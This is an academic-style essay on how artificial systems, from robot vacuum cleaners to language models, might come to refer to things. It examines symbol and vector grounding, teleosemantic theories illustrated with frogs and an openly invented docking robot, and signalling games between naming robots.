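# Constitutive accounts and performance criteria for reference in artificial representations

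## Two questions about what an artificial state refers to

A name is about the person who bears it, a map is about certain streets, and someone's belief that Paris is crowded is about Paris. Philosophers say that a state or sign has aboutness, or intentionality, when it concerns something beyond itself. Rocks and lakes generally lack it, but artificial systems are a harder case. A robot keeps a record of where the furniture stands, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) writes paragraphs on uranium and elections. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether anything inside these machines is itself about furniture or uranium, or whether the people who build and use them supply all of the aboutness.

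### Vehicle, content and reference

Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives the example of a car's fuel gauge, where the position of the needle is about the amount of fuel in the tank. The needle's position is the vehicle, the physical state that carries content, and the content is, say, that the tank is a quarter full. Content determines when a representation is correct. Reference is the relation between a representation and the particular thing, kind or property it is about, so the needle refers to the fuel level in this tank and not in another car's. If the float sticks and the needle stays at a quarter when the tank is empty, the needle misrepresents the fuel level, because its content doesn't match the facts. It is still about the tank, since otherwise it could not be wrong about the tank. Müller (2007) makes this point in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, writing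 that misrepresentation is also representation.

Two expressions can differ in content but refer to the same things. Speaks adapts an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine: if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, then "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" refer to the same animals but attribute different properties to them. An expression can also have content without referring to anything, as "Zeus" does.

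The gauge gets its content from the engineers who calibrated it and the drivers who know how to read it. Without them, the needle would be a piece of metal that moves with the fuel level. Content that a state or sign gets from the interpretation, intention or practice of others is called derived content. Many philosophers hold that words and maps also have derived content, which comes from the thoughts of speakers and map-readers. Those thoughts must then get their content in some other way, or there would be a regress.

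Müller mentions a robotic vacuum cleaner, the work of Peter Wallis, that maps its surroundings on a grid. One cell of such a grid might hold the number 1 whenever the sensors have met an obstacle at a certain spot by the sofa. The stored number is the vehicle, the spot is what it refers to, and the content is that something blocks the way there. If glare on the sensor sets the number to 1 when the floor there is bare, the robot misrepresents the floor and steers around an obstacle that doesn't exist.

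Is this content derived as well? Nobody reads the grid as they would a gauge. The steering program uses the number directly, and the number would go on guiding the robot even if every engineer forgot what it stood for. But engineers chose the format and the purpose. Müller finds the same ambiguity in robots that Rodney Brooks built around 1990 to work without a central model of the world. Some of their internal states depend on the sensors, so they could count as representing the surroundings. Others could count as goals, but only because a designer set them to produce the desired behaviour.

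### The symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this worry about computers its best-known form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). His target was the symbolic AI of the time, in which programs manipulated word-like symbols by explicit rules. He defines a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer, that rules combine and recombine purely by their shape. People must also be able to systematically interpret the combinations as being about something. The numerals in a desk calculator are a simple example. The figure "2" does not resemble twoness, and the calculator's rules do not depend on what "2" means, yet users can read every result as a true statement about numbers. Harnad's 2003 encyclopedia article of the same title locates that meaning in the users' heads, not in the calculator. The problem is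 how the interpretation could belong to the system itself when the system operates only on shapes.

Harnad illustrates the difficulty with someone who has to learn Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads to more unknown characters, never to anything outside the book. He considers this difficult but possible, because people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on their first language and experience of the world. In his harder version, the learner has to acquire Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary, which he thinks is impossible. He adds in a note that even the whole of Chinese literature would not help. He wrote this note decades before anyone trained a program on a large share of the text on the internet, but it is the part of his argument that matters most for language models.

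His own remedy grounds symbols in two kinds of sensory representation. "Iconic" representations are analogue copies of the patterns that objects cast on a system's sensory surfaces, and "categorical" ones keep only the features that reliably separate, for instance, horses from mules. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, and symbols defined by combining them inherit their grounding. For example, a learner who can recognise horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a striped horse, can pick out the first zebra she meets. *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, a post of December 2025, takes much the same view and estimates that perhaps as few as 1,000 content words need direct grounding, since definitions could in principle supply the rest of the language. On this view, the test for a language model is whether it has learned even that many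 categories by sensorimotor trial and error.

### From symbols to vectors

Language models compute with vectors rather than with symbols in the 1990 sense. A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and encodes each as a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with very many dimensions. Layers of learned operations then transform these vectors according to the surrounding text and produce a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, an automatic procedure compares this prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that govern its operations) to make that token more probable in that context. Once the model has trained on hundreds of billions of words, tokens that occur in similar contexts have vectors that lie close together, so "tea" is near "coffee" and both are far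 from "parliament". Fine-tuning then changes the parameters set in pretraining so that the model's outputs meet standards such as helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy.

Unlike the shape of a symbol, the position of "tea" in this space is not arbitrary, because it reflects how people use the word. Harnad even held in 1990 that neural networks escape his problem as long as they are not meant to be symbol systems. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reply that replacing symbols with numbers does not obviously help, since the numbers encode statistical relations between tokens, and the learner in the dictionary already had relations between tokens. Their new version, the vector grounding problem, is whether a model's vectors are ever about tea or only about which words appear with "tea".

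### Five things that "grounding" can mean

Part of the difficulty in answering is verbal. Coelho Mollo and Millière found researchers using "grounding" for five different relations:

- Referential grounding connects a representation with the thing in the world that it is about, as "Paris" is connected with the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a concept with perceptual and motor representations in the same system. The concept of football has it if it is tied to the look of a pitch, the sound of a ball and the movement of kicking.
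- Relational grounding connects words with other words: "bachelor" with "unmarried" and "male".
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers achieve when they check and repair their exchange until they take it in the same way.
- Epistemic grounding connects expressions with a store of information. The medical program MYCIN, from the 1970s, searched a base of rules and facts about blood infections before it suggested a diagnosis.

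A language model has extensive relational grounding, and one that looks things up in a database also has some epistemic grounding. Neither kind of grounding determines whether the model's states are about anything outside text. Indefinitely many networks of words are internally coherent, so something other than coherence must explain why the model's network fits our world. MYCIN's rules about bacteria are also strings of symbols, so their connection with bacteria needs explaining too. Communicative grounding helps speakers agree on how to use words, but it presupposes that each speaker's contributions already have some content.

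Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment against sensorimotor grounding, the most tempting substitute. Imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people sense and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its representation of "dog" would be richly tied to barking, fur and the tug of a lead. But the network has only predicted recordings, just as a language model has only predicted text, so it remains open whether its states are about dogs or about regularities in the recordings.

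This is a little hard on Harnad, who did not mean to tie symbols only to other representations. He links his iconic and categorical representations to objects by what he calls a purely causal connection, which runs from the object through the sense organ to the changes that learning leaves behind. But he also concedes that an icon no more means its object than the image in a camera does, so the question of what turns a causal connection into reference remains open. Even an opponent, Cojocariu (2026), who argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved, agrees on this step and accepts that referential grounding is the only one of the five kinds of grounding that bears on the problem.

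The final version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), keeps this conclusion and argues that language models can meet the conditions for reference. In a 2026 Brains Blog post with the same title, Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. For example, a state of the vacuum cleaner may refer to a spot on the floor even if the vacuum cleaner understands nothing.

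### What makes a state refer, and how anyone can tell

What a state refers to and why it refers to that are different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) explains the difference through an anthropologist studying table manners. She may list which actions a community counts as rude, or she may ask what about these people makes them subject to these rules rather than others. A constitutive account of reference answers the second kind of question by explaining which facts make a state refer to what it does. Shea's *Naturalising Representational Content* poses this question for internal states, asking what makes something a representation and what gives it its particular content.

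Correlation alone is not enough for a state to refer to something. Müller retells an Australian joke about a "weather rock" that hangs from a tree outside a club, beside a sign explaining that if the rock is wet, it is raining, and if it swings, it is windy. The rock's states carry information about the weather as reliably as a thermometer's carry information about temperature, and any other rock on a string would work as well. A thermometer seems to differ because it has a job, indicating temperature, while a rock as such has none. But the thermometer got its job from its makers, so its content looks derived. Teleosemantics, a family of theories that base content on functions and functions on a history of selection or learning, is an attempt to explain how a state could have such a job without anyone interpreting it.

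A further question is how to find out whether a state refers, and how well. Acids are a useful comparison. On the usual textbook definition, an acid is a substance that readily gives up hydrogen ions. Acids also turn blue litmus paper red, which is how schoolchildren detect them, but turning litmus red is not what makes something an acid. Red ink colours the paper without being acidic, and dry citric acid leaves dry paper blue. Chemists can tolerate these errors because their account of acids explains why the paper changes colour and when it will mislead. Tests for reference can't be checked in this way, because there is no agreed account of reference to check them against.

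Performance criteria are measurable standards of behaviour by which people judge a claim of reference, so they are possible tests for reference. One is communicative success, the share of exchanges in which a receiver acts correctly on a sender's signal. Another is robustness, or how far an outcome, or the link between a state and its referent, survives stated changes in conditions. Both come in degrees, and a low score may mean either that a state refers to nothing or that it refers to dogs, say, but often misrepresents them. For example, a fuel gauge with a sticking float would do badly on any such test but would still be about the tank.

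How, then, are the two kinds of answer related? There are at least four possibilities.

Performance may be evidence of reference, as litmus turning red is evidence of acid. Two systems could then get the same score even though only one of them refers, but the score would still be useful if systems that score well usually do refer. Anyone who takes this view needs to give a reason to expect this of machines.

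Successful performance may instead be part of what reference is, as winning races is part of being a champion, rather than only evidence of it. Harnad leans this way in 1990. He writes that if a symbol system can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to, then its behavioural capacity "fixes" their interpretation and the meanings are intrinsic to the system. In 2003 he is more guarded. He still equates grounding with the capacity to pick out referents, but he allows that a robot with all of that capacity might lack meaning, because it might lack consciousness. On this view, performance can constitute grounding without constituting meaning.

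Another response is to replace the constitutive question with the measurements. Alan Turing did something similar in 1950, when he substituted an imitation game for the question whether machines can think. For reference, the proposal is that once researchers know how reliably a system's signals guide action, and under which changes they stop doing so, no further question is worth asking. Its defenders have to explain the difference between a state that is wrong about the tank and a state that was never about the tank, or show that there is no real difference.

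A constitutive account and a performance criterion may also concern different things. A test of how well people act on a model's sentences may measure the use of English words, whose reference English speakers had already fixed, while a theory of the model's vectors concerns states that those people never read. A high score would then neither support nor undermine a claim about what the vectors refer to.

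## Teleosemantics, or reference fixed by a history of selection

The weather rock outside the Australian club can't be wrong about rain. If someone empties a bucket over it, the rock is just wet for a different reason. States that refer can be wrong, and a theory of reference has to explain how. Teleosemanticists explain it with functions, because a heart or a thermometer can have a function and fail to perform it.

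### Why correlation leaves no room for error

On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition of the information one event carries about another, an event R indicates a condition C if C is certain to obtain whenever R occurs, at least while particular background conditions hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* retells his example of a doorbell. If only visitors ever ring the bells in a neighbourhood, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. But if people start making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels may ring them too. Once they do, a ring no longer makes a visitor certain, so no ring indicates a visitor, and a squirrel's ring is therefore not a false indication of one.

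Artiga's *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity* discusses a weaker definition that tolerates exceptions, on which R carries information about C if C is more probable when R occurs than when it does not, for some common natural reason. This condition is very easy to meet. The low-frequency calls of fin whales correlate with the breeding season, the presence of a male, migration and the absence of sea ice, and the correlations don't determine which of these a call is about. A false signal carries the same information as a true one, because the correlation holds for the type of signal, not for the single occasion.

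A state's causes alone don't explain how it can be mistaken. Suppose a state refers to whatever causes it, and someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused her "cat" state, so that state would refer to cats or crumpled paper, and she would have made no mistake. Every other apparent error would likewise add its cause to what the state refers to. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after an argument by Jerry Fodor.

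### Functions and what selection preserves

Natural selection preserved hearts because they pumped blood, and the thumping noise they make was a side effect. Most teleosemanticists hold that this history gives hearts the function of pumping. A heart too diseased to pump still has that function, since it belongs to a lineage that selection preserved for pumping. A function in this sense therefore sets a standard that a particular heart can fail to meet. The standard is purely descriptive and doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything.

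Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. This definition also covers a man who grips a live electric pole and can't let go because of the current. His grip lets the current through and persists because it does so, yet nobody would say that this is what his grip is for. Karen Neander's 1991 definition requires natural selection instead. An item's function is whatever earlier items of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so led to the selection of the genes behind it. Some versions count only recent selection, because functions can lapse. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors for flight, but flippers do not have the function of flying.

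A designer's intentions can give a thermometer its function, but intentions already have content, so the theory needs a selection process that can work without anyone intending the result. Evolution is one such process, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists others that teleosemanticists have proposed, including learning, conditioning and the spread of cultural practices. Justin Garson suggests that a process can qualify by retaining some items rather than others, even if it never copies them. His suggestion matters for machines because training strengthens some of a robot's internal connections at the expense of others, even though the robot doesn't reproduce.

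### The schema

Artiga sets out the standard version of teleosemantics, which is close to that of Ruth Millikan, as a definition with three clauses. It involves a producer, which makes the representation, and a consumer, which acts on it. If selection may include learning as well as evolution, the definition comes to this. A state of type R has content C if and only if:

1. Tokens of R stand between a producer and a consumer that cooperate by means of them, and one can describe all of this without mentioning content.
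2. The producer has the function of making R when C obtains.
3. C is the condition, specific to R, that explains why the consumer's responses to R succeeded in the past, and so why selection preserved the arrangement.

Artiga applies the clauses to the white-browed scrubwren, a small bird that gives a trilling call when a predator approaches. The calling bird is the producer, and the birds that hear the call and flee are the consumers. Fleeing took time and energy and benefited the birds only when there was danger nearby, so the call means roughly that there is danger around. If a scrubwren trills at a falling branch, its call still has this content, and the content is false.

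The consumer's response can also distinguish one content from another. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. These responses helped them survive leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, so the three calls have different truth conditions, although all of them help monkeys avoid being eaten.

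On this account, a representation that is usually wrong can still have a definite content. A beaver that senses danger splashes the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. A splash could mean danger even if most splashes were false alarms, as long as the true alarms saved enough beavers to explain why selection preserved the habit.

Some signals have no history of selection of their own. Honeybees that return to the hive perform a dance whose angle shows the direction of nectar relative to the sun and whose number of waggles shows the distance. A bee may perform a dance that no bee has performed before, and that dance can't have helped any earlier bee. Teleosemanticists reply that selection preserved a mechanism rather than individual dances, that the mechanism relates a range of dances to a range of places by a fixed rule, and that this rule gives the new dance its content. Millikan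 makes a similar point about an octopus whose skin takes on a pattern that no octopus has shown before. The pattern has the function of hiding the animal in this setting because of the function of the mechanism that produced it.

In 1996, Peter Godfrey-Smith raised the worry that explaining a success by a true representation is circular, since content itself depends on success. If a true belief about the fridge is by definition the kind that leads to beer, then saying that John got his beer because his belief was true explains very little. Artiga answers that only past successes fix a state's content, so they leave open whether acting on it now will succeed. He compares such states to elephants' tusks, which evolved by selection but now get elephants killed for their ivory.

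### Millikan, Neander and Papineau

Millikan's theory, first published in 1984, explains a state's content mainly in terms of its consumer. She asks how earlier consumers of that kind used the state to perform their function, and what had to be true of the world for them to do so. She calls this a Normal condition, though it may hold on only a minority of occasions. She counts as content only conditions that vary with the state according to a rule, as the location of nectar varies with a bee's dance, so she excludes constant requirements such as gravity and oxygen.

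Neander starts from the producer of a representation. Her theory, like Dretske's later work, belongs to an informational branch of teleosemantics. Millikan argued against that whole branch that carrying information can't be a state's function. A function is something an item does, so it concerns the item's effects, but the information a state carries depends on its causes. Neander replies that responding is something a system does, and that to respond to a thing is to be caused by it to do something else. A visual system can therefore have the function of going into a certain state in response to red, and on her theory that state represents red.

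But the visual system also responds to the light that a red object reflects, and to the pattern that this light makes on the retina. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Neander's rule for choosing among these causes. A state R represents a distant cause C, and not a nearer cause P, if two things hold:

- Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
- If selection also favoured it for producing R in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

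On Neander's account, a visual state represents a tomato's colour rather than the light reaching the eye because the eye responds to the tomato by responding to the light, and not the other way round. Neander offers this account only for sensory and perceptual states. It cannot explain all thought, because people can think about tomorrow even though tomorrow does not cause their thoughts.

Papineau, who published his theory in the same year as Millikan, begins with desires. The content of a desire is the effect for which selection favoured it, such as getting food. A belief gets its content from the desires it serves. Suppose a desire for food and a certain belief send someone to the fridge. Going there will satisfy the desire only if there is food in the fridge, so the belief is that there is food in the fridge. Like Millikan, Papineau ties content to benefit. But his theory applies to whole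 beliefs and desires, so it has trouble with new ones. The encyclopedia's example is the desire to dance round a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing carrots for horns. Nobody has had that desire before, so selection can't have favoured it for any effect. Papineau can answer that concepts get their content from the familiar beliefs and desires in which they appear, and that people then combine these concepts in new ways. But he has to explain why only some desires get their content from their parts.

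### The frog

A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Usually this is an insect, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet rolled past it. Philosophers have argued for decades about what the state in the frog's visual system represents, because the answer determines whether a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake about it.

On Millikan's theory, the state represents frog food. The prey-catching system is the state's consumer, and its function is to feed the frog. It did this only when there was food where the frog snapped. A pellet isn't food, so the frog misrepresents it.

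On Neander's theory, the state represents something small, dark and moving. The frog's visual system responds to size, shade and motion but not to nutrients, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. The pellet is small, dark and moving, so the frog represents it correctly even though it isn't food. The frog can still make errors. If its thalamus is damaged, it will snap at an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, which the state does not have the function of responding to.

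On Papineau's theory, the frog's state represents food if the frog has something like a desire for food and a belief that guides it. But Papineau doubts that content is determinate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires, so if the frog lacks these, there may be no fact about whether its state represents food or small moving things. Nicholas Agar argues that the state represents small, dark, moving food, because all of these properties played a part in the mechanism's selection.

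Everyone agrees about what the frog does, but the disagreement is about more than words, and Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu makes it sharper. The kimu are imaginary creatures, all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a certain brain state in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone. Pietroski thinks it obvious that these kimu see red and like it. If someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, they will rush towards it. On Neander's theory their state represents red. On Millikan's it does not, and means instead that there are fewer snorf this way, although a living kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one.

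Millikan accepts this result. She argues that a state must be able to represent properties other than those that cause it, because otherwise a tortoise could not think of something as food, given that nobody can see nutritional value. In *How Frogs See the World* (2012), Peter Schulte proposes a test that doesn't depend on intuitions about imaginary animals. He argues that the contents a theory assigns should fit the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour, and that Millikan's theory fails this test. Mainstream vision scientists hold that vision represents a thing's visible surface before it represents any invisible property, which supports him. This is a good reason to prefer Neander's answer for early stages of vision. It less clearly settles the content of states that guide action more directly, where Millikan's question of what the consumer needed seems more natural.

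### An invented robot that learns to dock

The robot in this example and all the numbers are invented. A battery-powered robot trains in a room with 20 identical wall panels. In each of 100 trials, a charger sits behind one panel, hidden from the robot's camera. Trainers hang a red lamp over a panel, following a list meant to match the charger's position. The list is correct in 95 trials but wrong in the other five, so in those five the lamp hangs over a different panel from the one hiding the charger.

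The robot has a "lamp" state, which occurs when red light reaches the camera and records the light's direction. The links from the camera to this state, and from this state to the wheels, start out weak and random. Whenever the battery starts to charge, a learning rule strengthens the links that were active on the way to the charger. By the end of training, the robot drives straight to the lamp. Panels with the lamp over them hid the charger 95% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for panels without it, so the lamp state carries a lot of information about the charger on the weaker definition. On Dretske's strict definition, it does not indicate the charger, because 95% falls short of certainty.

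On Millikan's theory, the consumer of the lamp state is the steering system. Training preserved the steering system's links because driving towards the light brought the robot to power, which happened only when the charger was there. The lamp state therefore represents that there is a charger in that direction, and it was false in the five trials with a mistaken lamp.

On Neander's theory, the state's content is that there is a red lamp in that direction. The camera is sensitive to red light and not to chargers, so training can't have favoured the robot for responding to chargers. Under her rule, the state represents the lamp rather than the light at the lens, because the robot responds to the lamp by means of the light. The state was true in the five odd trials, although the robot failed to find power.

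Papineau's answer depends on the rest of the robot. If a low-battery signal functions as a desire for power, the lamp state is true when driving that way would satisfy that desire, so its content concerns the charger. If the robot has only one link from lamp to wheels, it has nothing like separate beliefs and desires, and Papineau could say that the lamp state's content is indeterminate between lamp and charger.

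Now the trainers switch off learning and put the robot in a new room, where they hang the lamp over a randomly chosen panel. The lamp no longer carries any information about the charger. The robot still drives to the lamp, and its docking rate drops from 95% to 5%, or one panel in 20.

| Theory | Content of the lamp state | Five odd training trials | New room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Charger in that direction | False | False in about 95% of trials |
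| Neander | Red lamp in that direction | True | True in every trial |
| Papineau, with a state like a desire | Charger in that direction | False | False in about 95% of trials |
| Papineau, without one | Indeterminate between lamp and charger | No definite answer | No definite answer when lamp and charger are apart |

The content stays the same in the new room on every version of the theory, because the history that fixed it has not changed. Performance collapses, but that doesn't show that the lamp state has stopped referring, or even that it is usually wrong. On Neander's theory, the robot now fails 95% of the time without misrepresenting anything. We therefore cannot tell from the docking rate alone whether the robot is misrepresenting chargers or correctly representing lamps.

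If the trainers leave learning switched on, the content may change as well. Driving to the lamp is rarely rewarded in the new room, so the learning rule no longer does much to maintain the old links. Suppose the trainers then reward the robot for keeping away from the lamp, which now hangs over a hole in the floor. On a version of teleosemantics that counts only recent selection, the lamp state would eventually stop representing a charger and start representing a hazard, at least for Millikan. Nobody has a principled way to say how many trials this would take.

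Oddly, Neander's rule also seems to make the content in this example depend on what powers the lamp. In the original room the charger did not cause the lamp to shine, because the trainers put both in place. Suppose instead that the charger's current lights the lamp. The charger is then a more distant cause of the lamp state, and the robot responds to the charger by responding to the lamp. Neander's rule now seems to select the charger as the content, although the robot's circuits and movements are unchanged. A defender can accept this, since on any teleosemantic theory content depends on more than what is inside the machine, but it means that an engineer could not establish the content by studying only the robot.

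A critic may object that the trainers chose to reward charging, so the robot's content is as derived as a fuel gauge's. The defender's best answer is that training could preserve the lamp state without anyone interpreting it. The links would have the same history if the lamp had hung over the charger by accident. Still, people wrote the learning rule for a purpose, and teleosemanticists do not agree on which kinds of selection can give a state content. This disagreement also matters for language models, whose training preserves some internal changes because they improve a score that people chose.

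### Is the content determinate?

PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* names indeterminacy as the main objection to all teleological theories. It seems that a function can be described equally well in several ways, and if a representation's content depends on which description someone prefers, its history of selection alone has not fixed that content.

Fodor used the example of a frog to argue that a history of selection leaves reference indeterminate. Suppose that in the frog's habitat all flies are small, dark, moving things, and vice versa. If snapping at flies helped frogs to survive, then snapping at small, dark, moving things helped them equally. The standard reply is that selection is a causal process, so it can depend on one property and not another even when the two always occur together. For example, hearts that pump also thump, but only the pumping helped to preserve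 hearts.

Fodor answered that some properties are too closely tied for this, such as having three sides and having three angles, or having a heart and having kidneys. Hearts and kidneys have different effects, so a mechanism could respond to one and not the other. If three-sidedness and three-angledness have all the same effects, teleosemanticists can count them as a single property that people represent in two ways. The two representations would then refer to the same property but differ in their vehicles, or in the simpler concepts that make them up.

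The causal reply does not deal with a harder case, which Neander herself raised. A gene in an antelope changes the shape of its haemoglobin, which increases its oxygen uptake. The antelope can then move to higher ground with richer summer pasture, which makes it healthier and more likely to breed. Every step in this chain helped to preserve the gene, so none is a side effect like the thump of the heart. The frog's detector also worked through a chain. It responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, and the catch fed the frog. Selection favoured the whole chain, and it doesn't single out one link as the content.

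Dretske found a related difficulty in certain ocean bacteria, whose tiny internal magnets pull them towards magnetic north and so down into low-oxygen sediment, where they can survive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. It is unclear whether the internal magnets have then misrepresented where the safe water is or correctly represented the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske at one point suggested that only creatures that can keep learning new ways to detect a thing can represent it determinately. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, so even a learner ends up with a finite list of nearer causes that its states might represent instead of the thing itself.

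Millikan and Neander both answer by adding a condition to the appeal to functions. For Millikan, the mechanisms that use the magnets need the pull to lead towards less oxygen, whether or not it leads north. For Neander, the content must be something that the producer responds to. Each theory gives a fairly definite answer, at least in simple cases. But the answers differ, as they do for the robot, so resolving the indeterminacy that Fodor found in functions requires choosing between theories of content.

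Each answer also leaves problems unsolved. An infected fly harms a frog, and a nearby crow may eat a frog that stops to feed, so Millikan's method could yield the absurdly specific content "uninfected food with no crow about". Neander avoids this because frogs are not sensitive to infection, but she has difficulty explaining why vision represents objects rather than the light or the retina. Schulte has extended her theory by giving a central role to perceptual constancies, such as a white wall looking white at both noon and dusk. In a forthcoming paper listed on PhilArchive, Lance Balthazar challenges this extension with examples from colour constancy and the chemistry of colour.

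One can also accept some indeterminacy. Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, grants that what selection has favoured is often vague, but argues that the vagueness is local and most contents are determinate within quite narrow limits. Daniel Dennett and Papineau see no harm in indeterminacy for simple creatures. This is plausible for a bacterium, where little depends on the answer. It is harder to accept when measuring how often a machine misrepresents the world, because the robot's error rate in the new room is either 95% or zero, depending on which content we assign.

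### How representing begins

Wu (2026) raises a different objection in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, arguing that teleosemantics explains which content a state has but not how a physical system first comes to represent. Wu is concerned with states that stand for something, that the system uses in a way that is sensitive to what they stand for, and that can be wrong in a way that counts as a failure for the system itself and not only for an observer.

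Wu accepts that natural selection can operate without representation, but sees a problem with the other half of the theory, the consumer. Teleosemantics applies only where states already guide behaviour in the right way, and Wu thinks such a system is already using its states as representations. How a lineage came to have such a system is what needs explaining. Wu also rejects the reply that every theory must start somewhere. Classical geneticists could take genes for granted because they were trying to explain inheritance, not the existence of genes, but an explanation of how the first replicator arose can't appeal to replication.

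Teleosemanticists can reply that Wu asks for something outside their theory's scope, and Wu agrees that they did not design it for this question. A stronger reply is that guiding behaviour is not enough for representing. Clause 1 of the schema requires a description of the producer and the consumer that doesn't mention content, and the robot example shows how such a description could go. In an early trial, a weak, random link sends the wheels towards the red light. The light has guided the robot, but the lamp state has no content, because training has not yet preserved the link for anything it does. The battery charges, the learning rule strengthens the link, and after more trials like this the link is there because it led to the charger. The link now has a function, so the lamp state has content. No step requires the robot to represent anything beforehand.

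Wu anticipates answers of this sort and objects that describing physical states doesn't explain why they count as representations. Teleosemanticists would reply that their theory does explain this, because it is an account of what content is, much as chemists hold that water is H2O. Once someone has explained how the molecules formed, there is no further question of how they became water. This seems the right reply, but anyone who doubts that selection and use constitute content will think the story of the robot hasn't explained why its states are representations.

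Wu's requirement that error be a failure for the system itself is harder to meet. With learning switched off, nothing in the robot changes when it drives to a bare panel. With learning on, a run of failures may change its links, but this registers only that the robot didn't get power, not that its lamp state was false. A frog that swallows a pellet may do no better, so a teleosemanticist could say that Wu has described a more advanced kind of representation than the earliest kind.

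This reply also implies that the lamp state refers to nothing the first time it guides the robot to the charger. Similarly, Swampman, an imaginary accidental duplicate of a living person, would act like that person without having any contentful states. The lamp state does refer after enough successful trials, but it does not begin to refer at any particular one of the hundred trials.

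## Communicative success as a test of reference

The invented robot's docking rate could not show whether its lamp state referred to lamps or chargers. Reference seems easier to test when one machine signals to another. If one robot emits a sound and another repeatedly drives to the right lamp, it is natural to conclude that the sound refers to the lamp. Researchers who build communicating robots have drawn this conclusion since the 1990s, mainly from communicative success.

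### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest exchange of this kind in *Convention* (1969). A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal that initially has no meaning. A receiver observes the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Exactly one act suits each state, and both players gain if the receiver chooses it, so neither has any reason to deceive the other.

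Suppose there are two equally likely states, a red light and a green light. The sender can send A or B, and the receiver can open or close a switch. The correct act is to open the switch when the light is red and close it when the light is green.

If the sender sends A whatever the light, the receiver learns nothing about the light and succeeds half the time. If the sender sends A for red and B for green, and the receiver opens on A and closes on B, they always succeed. They would also always succeed if both swapped the two signals, so the game has two perfect codes and provides no reason to prefer either.

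A second measure is mutual information, the amount by which the signal reduces uncertainty about the state. In Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not*, it takes this form, with H standing for entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in bits:

I(state; signal) = H(state) − H(state | signal)

For two equally likely states, H(state) = −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. The useless signal leaves the states equally likely, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A perfect signal leaves no uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

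| Sender | Receiver | Success | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | Opens on A | 50% | 0 bits |
| A for red, B for green | Opens on A, closes on B | 100% | 1 bit |
| A for red, B for green | Always opens | 50% | 1 bit |
| A for red, B for green | Closes on A, opens on B | 0% | 1 bit |

Mutual information depends only on how the sender uses the signals, while success depends on both players. A success rate of 50% could therefore mean that the signals are uninformative or that the receiver ignores them. A rate of 100% guarantees a full bit of information in this game, but it doesn't determine what the signal means. Signal A could be a report that the light is red or an instruction to open the switch, and the players would score the same either way.

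### Robots that name lights and colours

In 1997, Luc Steels and Paul Vogt had two mobile robots develop names for light sources from scratch. Vogt (2001), in *Symbol grounding in communicative mobile robots*, reports a more controlled version with better results. Two LEGO robots shared a small arena with four lights at different heights. Each robot had four light sensors at those same heights, so each light gave its strongest reading in a different sensor. The robots began with no categories and no words. A game went as follows:

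1. Both robots turned on the spot and recorded the lights they detected.
2. The speaker picked a light and looked for a category that fitted this light and no other. If it had none, it made a new one.
3. The speaker uttered its highest-scoring word for that category. If it had no word, it could make one up from syllables, such as "tyfo".
4. The hearer looked up the word and selected the light that matched.
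5. If both had selected the same light, both raised the word's score and lowered the scores of its competitors. If they had selected different lights, both lowered its score, and the hearer also linked the word to another light at random.

Random choice would have succeeded in 23.5% of games, and even a perfect vocabulary could have succeeded in only 79.5% on average, because the robots did not always detect the same lights. Vogt recorded 1,000 situations and replayed them on a computer in ten runs of 10,000 games each. Success rose to just under 80%, about the maximum possible. Each robot formed many categories for a single light, since the light looked different from different places, but the most common words almost always referred to one light each. In a typical run, the robots came to use "tyfo" rather than competing words as the name of one of the four lights.

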